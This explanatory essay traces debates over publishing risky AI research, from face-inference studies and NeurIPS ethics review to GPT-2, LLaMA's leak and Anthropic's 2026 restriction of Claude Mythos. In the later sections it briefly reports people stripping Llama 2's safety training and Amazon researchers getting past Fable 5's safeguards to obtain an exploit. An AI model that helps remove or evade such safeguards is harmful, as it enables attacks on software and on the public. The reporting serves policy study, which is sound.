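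Kosinski defended the study as a warning. He said that repressive governments could already be using similar methods, that the technology was unavoidable however offensive people found it, and that society needed to think about how to cope. The computer scientist Michael Kearns partly accepted this defense but did not want a stream of intrusive papers that all used the same excuse. Katie Shilton, who chaired an ethics committee for research on human-computer interaction, suggested that researchers who wanted to give such a warning could work with journalists and publish fewer instructions.

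Shilton's suggestion exposes a weakness in the defence. A researcher can warn people that photographs may reveal private information about them by showing that a method works and roughly how well, which takes much less detail than others would need to reproduce it. However, withholding the rest would make it harder for outsiders to discover what the software had learned, which Leuner's blurred pictures helped them to do.

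Publishing research as a warning makes even less sense when the feared use has already begun. In June 2019 a Reddit user posted a link to *Facial Feature Discovery for Ethnicity Recognition*, a journal article about software that distinguished Uyghurs, Tibetans and Koreans in China by their faces. The Chinese government was then holding large numbers of Uyghurs in camps, and one commenter found it "very dystopian" to read a professional account of how to recognise them. People already knew that the Chinese state might single out Uyghurs, and a better classifier could only make that easier.

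### Why a delay would not have helped

OpenAI had delayed GPT-2 to give others time to prepare for misuse by strangers. Hanna and Keyes, by contrast, objected mainly to gender inference being used as intended, by customers its makers would welcome. In March 2019, for example, some ticket machines in Berlin used it to give women a discount, according to VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software*. The operator meant well, but the machines could still misclassify a trans woman as a man in front of other passengers.

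A staged release would have been pointless for these systems. A smaller model that sorts people into two genders is open to the same objection as a larger one, and nobody is building a defence that a delay would give them time to finish. People can learn to doubt a news article, but they cannot easily change their voices or faces to avoid being classified.

Secrecy could even make matters worse. Scheuerman and colleagues could measure the errors because companies sold access to their classifiers. If the companies had offered them only to police forces, the same errors would have occurred, but outsiders could not have measured them. Withholding a model can slightly limit surveillance, since a small police department could not build its own, but it does not affect software that a company builds for its own customers.

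That July, Ovadya and Whittlestone had set out choices about what to release, when and to whom, which researchers face once they have a result. Hanna wanted them to ask earlier whether to produce it. Some researchers made that decision themselves. Joe Redmon, who created YOLO, a widely used program for recognising objects in pictures, announced in early 2020 that he had stopped doing computer-vision research because of its military and surveillance uses. Conferences also began to ask authors how their work would affect society.

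### What companies and the law have done since

Some companies stopped offering gender inference. Google's image service already had no gender classification when Scheuerman and colleagues tested it, though it still labelled a trans man with long hair and lipstick "lady". In 2020 Google stopped labelling people in pictures as "man" or "woman". IBM gave up general-purpose face analysis the same year, and in 2022 Microsoft announced it would retire its gender inference feature. Amazon kept its feature but advised customers against using it for decisions about a person's rights or access to services.

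The auditors wanted companies to go further and replace gender with descriptions such as "long hair" or "make-up", according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019). Such descriptions would serve many purposes at least as well. A shop selling hair products, for example, has more use for a customer's hair length than their gender. But Quaresmini and Zanotti reported in 2025 that gender classification was still spreading as a standard feature of commercial systems. They propose letting people correct the label, as they can correct a person who gets their gender wrong. This could work in an app that shows users how it has classified them, but is unlikely to work for a street camera that classifies people as they walk past.

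The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some of these systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act prohibits selling or using AI that sorts individuals by their biometric data, such as faces or voices, to infer their race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. A product based on Wang and Kosinski's method would clearly be illegal, as would one that claimed to infer race from a voice, which is one of the European Commission's examples.

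Gender is not on the list. In 2021 the EU's data-protection authorities asked for a ban on the automated recognition of human features in public places, including faces, voices and the way people walk, but lawmakers chose a narrower one. They also made an exception for labelling lawfully acquired biometric datasets. The police may use it to sort images by gender or age, for example, and developers may use it to check whether their training data is balanced.

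A commercial version of Speech2Face would be harder to classify under the ban, because it does not label ethnicity but generates a face from which people can guess it. The ban depends largely on what a system is designed to infer, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that this leaves questions about systems that allow a similar result without an explicit inference. The Act does not apply to scientific research, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, so the papers themselves would be unaffected.

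The Act requires precautions such as risk management and human oversight for high-risk systems, which include software that infers other legally protected characteristics from biometric data. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They will probably not cover gender either. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, assigning an age or gender to a customer for personalised advertising is not high-risk. The Commission issued the non-binding draft in May 2026, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026).

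The AI Act does require organisations that use biometric categorisation, including gender inference, to tell the people exposed to it. The Portuguese law firm VdA lists this duty among the rules that the EU did not postpone. The Act would probably still allow a Berlin ticket machine to guess a passenger's gender, as long as the operator put up a notice.

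## Conference ethics review and publication guidelines

Hanna thought somebody should have asked whether to build a voice-to-face system before anyone built it. In 2019 nobody was responsible for asking that question, since neither university ethics boards nor conference reviewers had to consider what a finished system might do to people.

### What the existing checks left out

A university's institutional review board examines research on human subjects. In the United States, these boards date to a 1974 law that followed public outrage over abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. Most computer science doesn't rely on volunteers as medicine does, so much of it never comes before a board. When a project does, the Department of Health and Human Services tells the board not to consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge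 gained in the research", so that approvals don't turn into political debates. If a team built a program that analyzes voices, for example, a board could ask how the team had obtained the recordings, but not how the police might use the program.

Conference reviewers judged technical merit, and many had no training in research ethics. Some branches of computing did more. The main computer-security symposia required authors who had exposed a flaw to explain what they had done about it. In human-computer interaction, an ethics committee chaired by Katie Shilton gave non-binding advice to conference organisers who asked for help. It received ten inquiries in 2019, mostly about methods, such as how much to pay online workers. Shilton found it much harder to say that a line of research shouldn't be done at all than to say that it had been done wrongly.

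In November 2019, EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, accepted two papers that caused an argument online. One described a program that generates reader comments on news articles, and the other an algorithm for predicting prison terms. A researcher complained on Twitter that the comment generator seemed useful mainly for trolling and disinformation. Another replied that publishing it was "the ethical choice", because openness makes people discuss the problem.

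Two of the comment paper's four authors worked for Microsoft. Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research laboratories, read the public argument over the paper and helped add a passage to the final version acknowledging that people could use the method to fake comments on a large scale for political manipulation. The team did not release its code. This outcome was reasonable, but it took a public dispute and the involvement of a senior Microsoft researcher to reach it. A similar passage about misuse would have done less for the prison-term paper, because setting sentences in court was its program's obvious purpose.

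### Proposals for a common standard

In 2018, Brent Hecht, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, and several colleagues had suggested a remedy on a website of the Association for Computing Machinery, the world's largest computer-science society. They observed that papers described the benefits of new technology but not the harms. Shevlane quotes them calling this "a serious and embarrassing intellectual lapse". They wanted peer reviewers to insist that authors consider all reasonable effects of their work, good and bad. If the harms seemed to outweigh the benefits, authors should discuss how other technologies or new policies might reduce the harms. Hecht's group chose peer review because it could already block publication.

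OpenAI and the Partnership on AI tested a different kind of review at their dinner in March 2019. Guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company, which had to decide whether to publish an invention together with its code, data and trained model. One invention generated video, and another found flaws in software. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley report in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that many guests thought it easier to prevent misuse while designing a project than after finishing it. Guests also doubted that a company could do more than delay a result, since other laboratories might publish something similar within months or years.

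Leibowicz and her co-authors then put three options to 20 researchers, a sample they acknowledged was unscientific. Some favoured openness in almost all cases, some wanted review before publication, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups. But the researchers agreed that if the field was going to restrict research, everyone should follow the same rules. The Partnership on AI later gave examples of problems that inconsistent rules could cause. For instance, a team might withhold its training data as too risky to release, and a conference that requires authors to publish their data might then reject the paper.

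In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (October 2019), the law professor Rebecca Crootof argues that the field should agree on its rules before the next difficult case. She credits OpenAI with starting the discussion but notes that it had considered mainly deliberate misuse and bias. She lists ten factors to weigh, including who might be harmed and how badly, how likely and how lasting the harm is, whether the victims would find out and could get redress, and what everyone loses if the work stays unpublished. She leaves open who should weigh these factors, and thinks different kinds of harm may need different bodies.

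Crootof also considers the objection that a company might exaggerate a danger to justify keeping valuable work to itself. She answers that the company can still disclose what its system does and why it is withholding the rest, so that others can criticise a poor excuse. This works only if outsiders can test the company's account, and EFF complained that they could not do so with GPT-2.

Another difficulty Crootof raises is that researchers can delay publication but cannot reverse it. Since nobody can foresee every misuse, someone who reasons only from this asymmetry will never publish. Crootof has no formula for avoiding that, but she suggests rewarding careful assessment, for example by making research grants depend on it.

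### What researchers thought in 2019

In a much larger survey that autumn, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 answered at least some of the questions (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of these, 59% agreed (20% strongly and 39% somewhat) that research institutions should practise "pre-publication review" of work that might do harm. In the question, this meant a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publication seriously. The question did not cover giving anyone the power to stop a paper, which would probably have been less popular.

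The survey also asked how openly researchers should share each part of their work. For a general description of the methods, 84% chose the strictest answer, that researchers must share it every time, but only 22% chose it for the trained model. OpenAI withheld the larger GPT-2 models but published a paper on GPT-2, so it met the requirement that most respondents supported. The anger of February 2019 may therefore have come from a vocal minority, or from dislike of the way OpenAI announced its decision. Seven months of argument may also have changed people's minds before the survey began.

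Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between university and company researchers in their views on sharing research. People who knew more about AI safety were more likely to support review. Respondents were somewhat more likely than nonrespondents to work at universities, and they had published less.

### The NeurIPS experiment of 2020

The organisers of NeurIPS 2020 put Hecht's idea into practice. One of them, whom Shevlane calls Taylor, said the previous year's committee had passed the problem on after complaints about several papers, including the one on voices and faces. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI laboratory DeepMind who led the new ethics review, did not think any single paper had been decisive.

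All authors now had to include a broader impact statement on their work's possible effects on society, good and bad. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and authors could write that it did not apply if their work was very theoretical. Reviewers checked whether the statement was adequate, but the organisers would not reject a paper for its statement alone.

Reviewers could also flag papers for ethical concerns. The organisers sent flagged papers with strong technical reviews to 22 ethics reviewers with expertise in subjects such as AI policy and fairness, according to Computational Complexity (2021). Reviewers flagged a few dozen of the roughly 10,000 submissions, and 13 went to the ethics reviewers. The organisers rejected four of these. They accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact statements or removed problematic datasets, as *Institutionalising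 Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports.

The organisers deliberately gave authors little guidance on what to write. Taylor expected the first year's statements to serve as precedents for later ones.

### What the authors wrote

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the published proceedings. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest were just "Not applicable", and about 10% of authors opted out in this or a similar way. The opt-out rate was 25% in theoretical work and 2% in applied work.

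Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and about twice as many synonyms of "strength" as of "limitation". Counting words is crude, because a statement can mention many small harms and omit the most important one. The differences between subjects are more informative. Statements in papers on computer vision, the field that produces face recognition, averaged 166 words, slightly below the overall average. Those in papers on language processing averaged 223 words, even excluding the longest statement overall, which was 4,337 words and came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3.

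A separate study, *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), examined 300 of the statements more closely. Ashurst and colleagues report that it found statements discussing privacy, jobs, the environment and system reliability, among other subjects. Gabriel thought the statements he read were much better than one would expect from purely technical authors. Some authors had thought hard about the task, but others resented it, and one wrote in a survey, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels."

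Peer review gave authors a reason to be bland. An academic whom Shevlane calls Khal pointed out that authors want above all to avoid annoying the reviewers, and will not risk a paper over an ethical opinion. People therefore wrote about uncontroversial subjects such as climate change. Several people also told Shevlane that company lawyers and press officers checked researchers' statements, because a journalist could easily turn a candid admission into a headline.

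Many papers also had no specific use that their authors could discuss. Researchers introduced backpropagation, the method for adjusting a neural network's parameters during training, in a 1986 paper. It now underlies every application of deep learning, but nobody writing an impact statement at the time could have said much about those applications. Most NeurIPS papers make a small improvement to methods that other people will combine and apply. Taylor said it would not help anyone to ask a mathematician to speculate about distant uses of a proof. Exempting such work is fair to its authors, but it includes some of the research that will matter most.

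Reviewers could also object to ethics statements that discussed the field as a whole. In the ethics statement of a paper submitted to ICLR 2022, another leading conference, the authors warned that very general AI might one day escape human control. After a reviewer asked for something more specific to the paper, they deleted the warning and wrote that they could foresee no negative social impact.

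### From statements to a checklist

New organisers dropped the compulsory section in 2021, after authors asked for more guidance and more flexibility. Authors instead filled in a checklist on good research practice, including whether they had discussed potential negative effects on society. They could do this anywhere in the paper.

The organisers also expanded ethics review. They recruited 105 ethics reviewers and sent them every flagged paper, including those likely to fail on technical grounds, because they wanted the process to be "educational, not prohibitive". Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The organisers accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made changes, and all eight eventually appeared. They rejected one because its authors could not realistically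 have made the necessary changes in time.

Whether a paper got an ethics review depended heavily on who happened to read it. As part of a wider experiment, two independent committees each reviewed the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 of them and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If the committees had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been

23 × 22 / 882 ≈ 0.6.

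The reviewers therefore did better than chance, but they disagreed about 39 of the 42 papers that either committee flagged.

The ethics reviewers also often disagreed with one another. Percentages given by Bengio and colleagues imply that, among papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers saw no ethical issue in about 35%, they split on about 26%, and neither cleared the remaining 39%. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers simply because they disliked them. Others had missed papers that clearly needed attention, which the organisers found late in the process by searching for keywords. These included papers on generating faces or voices. Research that combined the two had been debated two years earlier.

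Most papers with a problem had to add more discussion. Shevlane describes a 2021 paper on a program that identifies chess players by their style of play. The paper implied that its methods would work on other behaviour, such as writing, and the organisers asked the researchers to address the danger of identifying people this way. They left the method unchanged but added a section arguing that chess was a harmless setting in which to study the risk, and the conference accepted the paper. Shevlane concludes that the process governs how researchers write about risk more than it limits the spread of risky technology. He acknowledges that it may change how they think over time, but he did not try to measure this.

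Conferences on language processing adopted similar procedures. NAACL (2021) reported that reviewers had flagged 143 of its 1,797 main submissions, or 8%. It accepted seven papers with conditions, according to its *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021). Most conditions were requests for clarification about matters such as research on human subjects, which university boards already covered. ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service for such conferences, based its checklist largely on the NeurIPS one.

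### The rules in 2025 and 2026

NeurIPS published a Code of Ethics in 2023. That year, the share of papers flagged for ethics review fell from 4.37% to 3.77% (NeurIPS, 2023). The organisers saw this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. Some of the drop may be due to a change in the reviewers' form, which now required them to name at least one area of concern. In 2022, reviewers had named none for 80 of the 362 papers they flagged in the main programme.

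The code and the checklist were still in force in 2025, when the main programme received 21,575 submissions, more than twice as many as in 2020. In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) keeps the checklist compulsory but does not require a separate section on broader impacts. It tells reviewers that answering "no" to some of the questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and asks them to reward authors for being frank about possible harms. This at least addresses Khal's complaint, though authors still cannot know whether a particular reviewer will follow the advice.

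The 2026 code is firmer on some subjects than others. NeurIPS does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. The code also says that surveillance "should not be used to predict gender, race, sexuality" or other protected characteristics. A new voice-to-face paper could break this rule if its authors proposed the method for police work, as Wen and colleagues did, but perhaps not if they presented the paper as a study of correlations.

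Under the code, researchers should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards. One such safeguard is requiring users to accept a code of conduct, as Salesforce did with CTRL, although that one was unenforceable. NeurIPS also asks that papers contain enough information for others to reproduce the results. Authors can satisfy both requests by describing a model fully and restricting access to its weights, though others may then replicate it, as they did with GPT-2.

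Ethics reviewers remain advisers. NeurIPS (2026) described their work as "not a disciplinary or punitive process" in its May call for volunteers, and asked each to review up to five papers. In extreme cases, the organisers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality.

### Does ethics review politicise science?

The four rejections of 2020 alarmed some researchers. One asked on Twitter since when conferences had policed the ethics of technical papers, and how the field could "guard against ideological biases in such reviews". New Vision Tech News' *scientific conferences in the business of policing the perceived ethics* (2020) also quotes a reply from Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture. She thought such critics lacked the humility to admit they had no skill in qualitative work.

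Her reply does not answer the question about bias, and the 2021 figures suggest the question was reasonable. If two ethics reviewers disagree about a quarter of the papers they both read, a paper's treatment depends partly on who reviews it, and the reviewers' politics may be one reason. Reviewers also disagree about technical merit, but authors can usually respond to a technical criticism with a proof or another experiment.

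Ethics review has had little practical effect so far. In 2020 and 2021, NeurIPS received more than 18,000 submissions to its main programme and rejected five on ethical grounds. The GPT-3 paper won a Best Paper award in 2020, although both OpenAI and its critics worried about bias and misuse. A conference that rejected every advance somebody considered dangerous would lose many of its best papers, and its members would not accept that.

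Gabriel said that most researchers he met seemed relieved to be able to discuss these matters openly. He ran the process, so he may have heard less from its opponents, some of whom may have been afraid to speak up. But the support for pre-publication review in the survey by Zhang and colleagues also suggests that opponents were not a majority.

### Reviewing work that is already public

The more serious practical objection is that conferences review papers too late. By then, the authors have spent months on the work and may already have put it online, which NeurIPS allows. The voice-to-face preprint had been public since May 2019, seven months before the conference where people objected to it. If the organisers had rejected it on ethical grounds, the authors would have lost a prestigious publication, but everyone could still have read the paper.

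The Partnership on AI has noted that a researcher who delays publishing because of worries about misuse can lose the credit to somebody who doesn't. Physicists faced a similar problem in 1939. Leo Szilard, who feared that Nazi Germany would build a nuclear bomb, persuaded colleagues to send their papers on fission to the journal *Physical Review*, which would record the date it received them but hold back publication, so the physicists could claim credit later. According to Shevlane, the plan failed when a French team published the key result in *Nature*. AI conferences have no comparable way of rewarding researchers for work they keep private.

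In May 2021 the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* made six recommendations, two of them for conferences and journals. The Partnership advised conferences and journals to include possible consequences among their criteria for peer review and to set up a separate process for judging risk. It advised individual researchers to state their work's contribution, purpose, possible consequences and computing use, and to make a habit of discussing such consequences. It said the heads of laboratories should review possible consequences earlier in a project and praise researchers who find problems. The Partnership also warned that its advice could backfire, for example by causing resentment of badly run procedures or a false sense of security.

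Ethics review early in a project is more likely than conference review to change what researchers build, because a team can still choose another dataset or drop the idea. University boards might help if they defined human subjects more broadly. Some scholars have proposed including the people whose photographs are used to train a system, who could then object before the work started. But reviews inside a laboratory are usually private, and a company that profits from a project has little reason to review it strictly. Conference review, though late, involves people from outside the laboratory.

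Hecht expects the main effect to be on what researchers choose to study, because few want to defend a harmful project in front of an audience. Before the pandemic, he met a student at a conference whose poster left out the obvious harms of the work. When the subject came up, the student agreed and said, "I don't want my research to succeed."

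## Hosted access and restricted models after GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI's staff argued that AI researchers should practise withholding models before any model was dangerous enough to require it. OpenAI practised this by releasing GPT-2 in stages, but it soon switched to hosted access for GPT-2's successor, keeping the weights on its own servers. It used staged release again in 2021 for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

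### Renting out GPT-3

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In June 2020 OpenAI opened an API that let customers' programs send text to OpenAI's servers and receive GPT-3's continuation. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that the company had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology.

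A developer that hosts its model can record every request, filter or shorten the reply, and close a customer's account, because all requests pass through its servers. OpenAI reviewed each application built on GPT-3 before it went live, asking who would use it, how open-ended it was and how its makers would deal with misuse. It promised to cut off anyone who used GPT-3 for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing. It considered applications riskiest if they let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. Two years later OpenAI launched an application of this kind, ChatGPT, but it could still monitor and filter what people did with it.

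OpenAI said it kept GPT-3's weights private because it needed money for its research, most organisations could not afford to run so large a model themselves, and it could respond to misuse more easily. By September it had received tens of thousands of applications for access and had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products, according to OpenAI (2020). The decision is poor evidence for either a commercial or a safety motive, because both favoured the same choice. A company interested only in income would also have kept the weights and wanted to keep spammers off its servers.

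The cost of training was another reason to host models. Salesforce's researchers had defended the release of CTRL partly on the grounds that other people can adapt a finished model cheaply. Fine-tuning Google's BERT for a new task cost about $3, for example, while training a large model cost $50,000 or more. They concluded that efforts to govern a model should not focus on its makers. A member of OpenAI's policy team, whom Shevlane calls Robin, drew the opposite conclusion from the same difference in cost. Robin argued that if few groups can afford to train a model, the one that does has a rare chance to influence how people use it, and gives up that chance by uploading the weights. A developer might want to keep that influence because people can find uses for a model that its developer did not foresee. OpenAI had worried about people using CLIP for surveillance, but had hardly considered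 another use they found for it, steering image generators towards a written description.

Comparable models took much longer to be openly published after GPT-3 than after GPT-2. *Publication decisions for large language models* reports that the delay after GPT-3 lasted more than two years.

Hosting also let OpenAI catch some misuse. OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to find and cut off state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With the weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without OpenAI knowing. They could still switch to another developer's model, and OpenAI had a commercial interest in how hosting compared with releasing weights.

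### What outside researchers lost

Tens of thousands of people applied to OpenAI's academic programme for GPT-3, and OpenAI began with what it called a "very limited number" of them. The first partners included the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, where Zellers and his colleagues had built Grover.

Hosted access hindered research, as Zellers had warned it might. A researcher can send text to a hosted model and study the replies, which is enough for many tests of what a model can do. But *Structured Access for Third Party Research* found that researchers had dropped some projects because they could not get suitable access to the most capable models. Other researchers could not explain their results because they did not know how the developer had designed or trained the model. The developer can also replace a hosted model at any time, so a researcher may be unable to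 repeat an earlier experiment.

Connor Leahy, who had kept his copy of GPT-2 private in 2019, helped found EleutherAI the following year to build an open model like GPT-3. This was less of a reversal than it sounds, because he had accepted an argument for giving safety research more time, and EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argued that an open model would allow more of that research. The group's largest model, released in 2022, had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3.

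### LLaMA and the return to open weights

In February 2023 Meta, Facebook's parent company, tried a compromise: it offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later somebody posted a link to a copy on the message board 4chan. Meta asked GitHub to take down a tool for downloading the files, but it could not delete the copies people already had. By the middle of March, programmers were running the smaller versions on laptops, and researchers at Stanford had spent less than $600 fine-tuning the smallest to follow instructions.

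OpenAI had warned of such leaks in 2019. When a laboratory shares weights, one careless recipient is enough to make them public. Weights are ordinary files, so each copy works as well as the original and needs no connection to the developer. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and it can sue people who break the licence only if it can find them.

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. In 2023 researchers at Palisade Research removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, for less than $200. They did not need leaked weights, because Meta had released Llama 2 for anyone to download that July.

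Early in 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, held an inquiry into whether the government should restrict open-weight releases. In its comment, OpenAI supported both open weights and hosted access. It proposed that developers, before releasing the weights of a highly capable model, test what a malicious user could turn it into by fine-tuning. In July the NTIA reported that it had too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for future models, and it advised the government to monitor the risks. The agency wanted to know how much danger open weights add to what people can already do with closed models and other tools, a question similar to the one biologists had asked about the horsepox paper.

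In August 2025, OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. Before the release, it ran the kind of test it had proposed to the NTIA by fine-tuning the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model fell short of the level that OpenAI's policy classed as high risk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already postponed the release for more safety tests.

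Competition mattered too. In January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. OpenAI still kept the weights of its best models private.

### Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. The reason was the model's skill at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the code attackers use to take advantage of them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was in a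 line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

Anthropic gave access to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. They could use Mythos only for cybersecurity. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in early June that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and reported that the first group had found over 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. Checking, reporting and repairing them was now the hard part.

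The term "responsible disclosure" suits Mythos much better than it did GPT-2, because the partners had specific flaws to fix before attackers got a similar tool. For unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details, a short code computed from the text that does not reveal it. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had written them in April.

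The public waited nine weeks for a version of the model. On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on one new model, as it explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anyone could use Fable 5, but separate programs called classifiers checked for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards, and only approved partners could use it. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on both products for 30 days, even from business customers, to investigate attacks spread over many requests.

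OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages by size, and each smaller model was worse at everything. Anthropic could give the public nearly all of a model's abilities and restrict only the dangerous ones, which is possible only when the model runs on the developer's own servers. The restriction on hacking has lasted longer than the nine weeks. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners, and in October Anthropic set up three levels of access that security professionals could apply for.

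### How critics used GPT-2

Mythos reminded many people of GPT-2. A RubicOnline columnist brought up the old accusation that OpenAI had exaggerated the risks to get attention. The columnist found Mythos impressive but less exceptional than Anthropic suggested, and cited a test by the security firm AISLE. The firm gave eight small, cheap models the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. All eight detected them, including the smaller gpt-oss model, which runs on a laptop.

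This test shows less than the columnist thought. Mythos had to find unknown flaws in large bodies of code, while AISLE's models only had to recognise flaws Mythos had already found. Writing an exploit is harder still. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes a test on the Firefox browser in which Mythos produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's previous best model produced two in several hundred attempts.

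Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, called the announcement "a PR success, if nothing else" in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. He said a large fraction of his colleagues thought Mythos was about what they had expected. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model and found it succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time. No model could do these tasks at all before April 2025. But the institute's targets had almost no defences, and Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared beating them to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper.

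Simon Willison, an independent software developer, thought calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to create buzz, but that the caution was probably justified this time. He found the risks credible and considered extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

Others accepted the danger but objected to Anthropic's power to decide alone who got Mythos. Companies and governments outside the first group were begging for access, according to Fortune (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, told the magazine it made no sense that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else". The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warned that a focus on restricting models could divert money from repairing the systems they attack. Anthropic's programme paid for some repairs, but only partners could use the model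 to look for flaws in their own software.

### The government steps in

Western governments took no part in the 2019 decisions. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for advanced models and stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department took Anthropic's two best models off the market.

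The department used export controls, which limit what foreigners may obtain. Its letter reached Anthropic on 12 June, three days after the release, and barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail.

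According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write an exploit for one of them. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit. The company trained a new classifier that blocked the method more than 99% of the time but also made Fable refuse more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

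If Amazon's researchers had found something worse, the order would have been a good argument for hosted access. The government could withdraw a model that, according to Anthropic, had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people, which it could not have done with GPT-2's weights after November 2019. But the same power can cut off customers who have done nothing wrong. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because the government had no formal tests or agreed threshold for deciding when a model is too dangerous. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

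On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wide release. In August officials reportedly completed the voluntary framework but did not publish it. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the president, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects that secret rules would let a president favour political allies or punish a company he dislikes, and the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court.

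### GPT-2 and Mythos compared

| | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Samples of text and a list of possible misuses | Thousands of unknown software flaws, working exploits and a test by a government institute |
| Ease of replication | Two students published a similar model after six months | In June Anthropic expected many companies to match it within 6 to 12 months |
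| Who decided | OpenAI | Anthropic in April; the US government as well from June |
| Access during the delay | Four research partners by August | About 50 organisations, then about 200 |
| What the public got | The full weights, after almost nine months | A safeguarded model on Anthropic's servers, after nine weeks |

The evidence for Mythos was far stronger, and outside experts could check some of it because Anthropic described in detail flaws that the software's maintainers had already repaired. Most of the rest remained secret, and Nature's *Too dangerous to release* noted that researchers without access could hardly judge whether all of Anthropic's fears were justified. EFF had made the same complaint about GPT-2.

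The two models differ more in who could end a delay than in how long it could last. Students with free computing power ended OpenAI's delay with GPT-2, but only another well-funded company was likely to match Mythos, and such companies have reputations to protect and can be regulated. A week after Mythos, OpenAI announced its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and gave it only to vetted users. OpenAI had hoped for this kind of coordination in 2019, but one less cautious company could undo it by releasing its model's weights. Hosting does not guarantee secrecy either, since *Nature* mentions reports that some people had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos.

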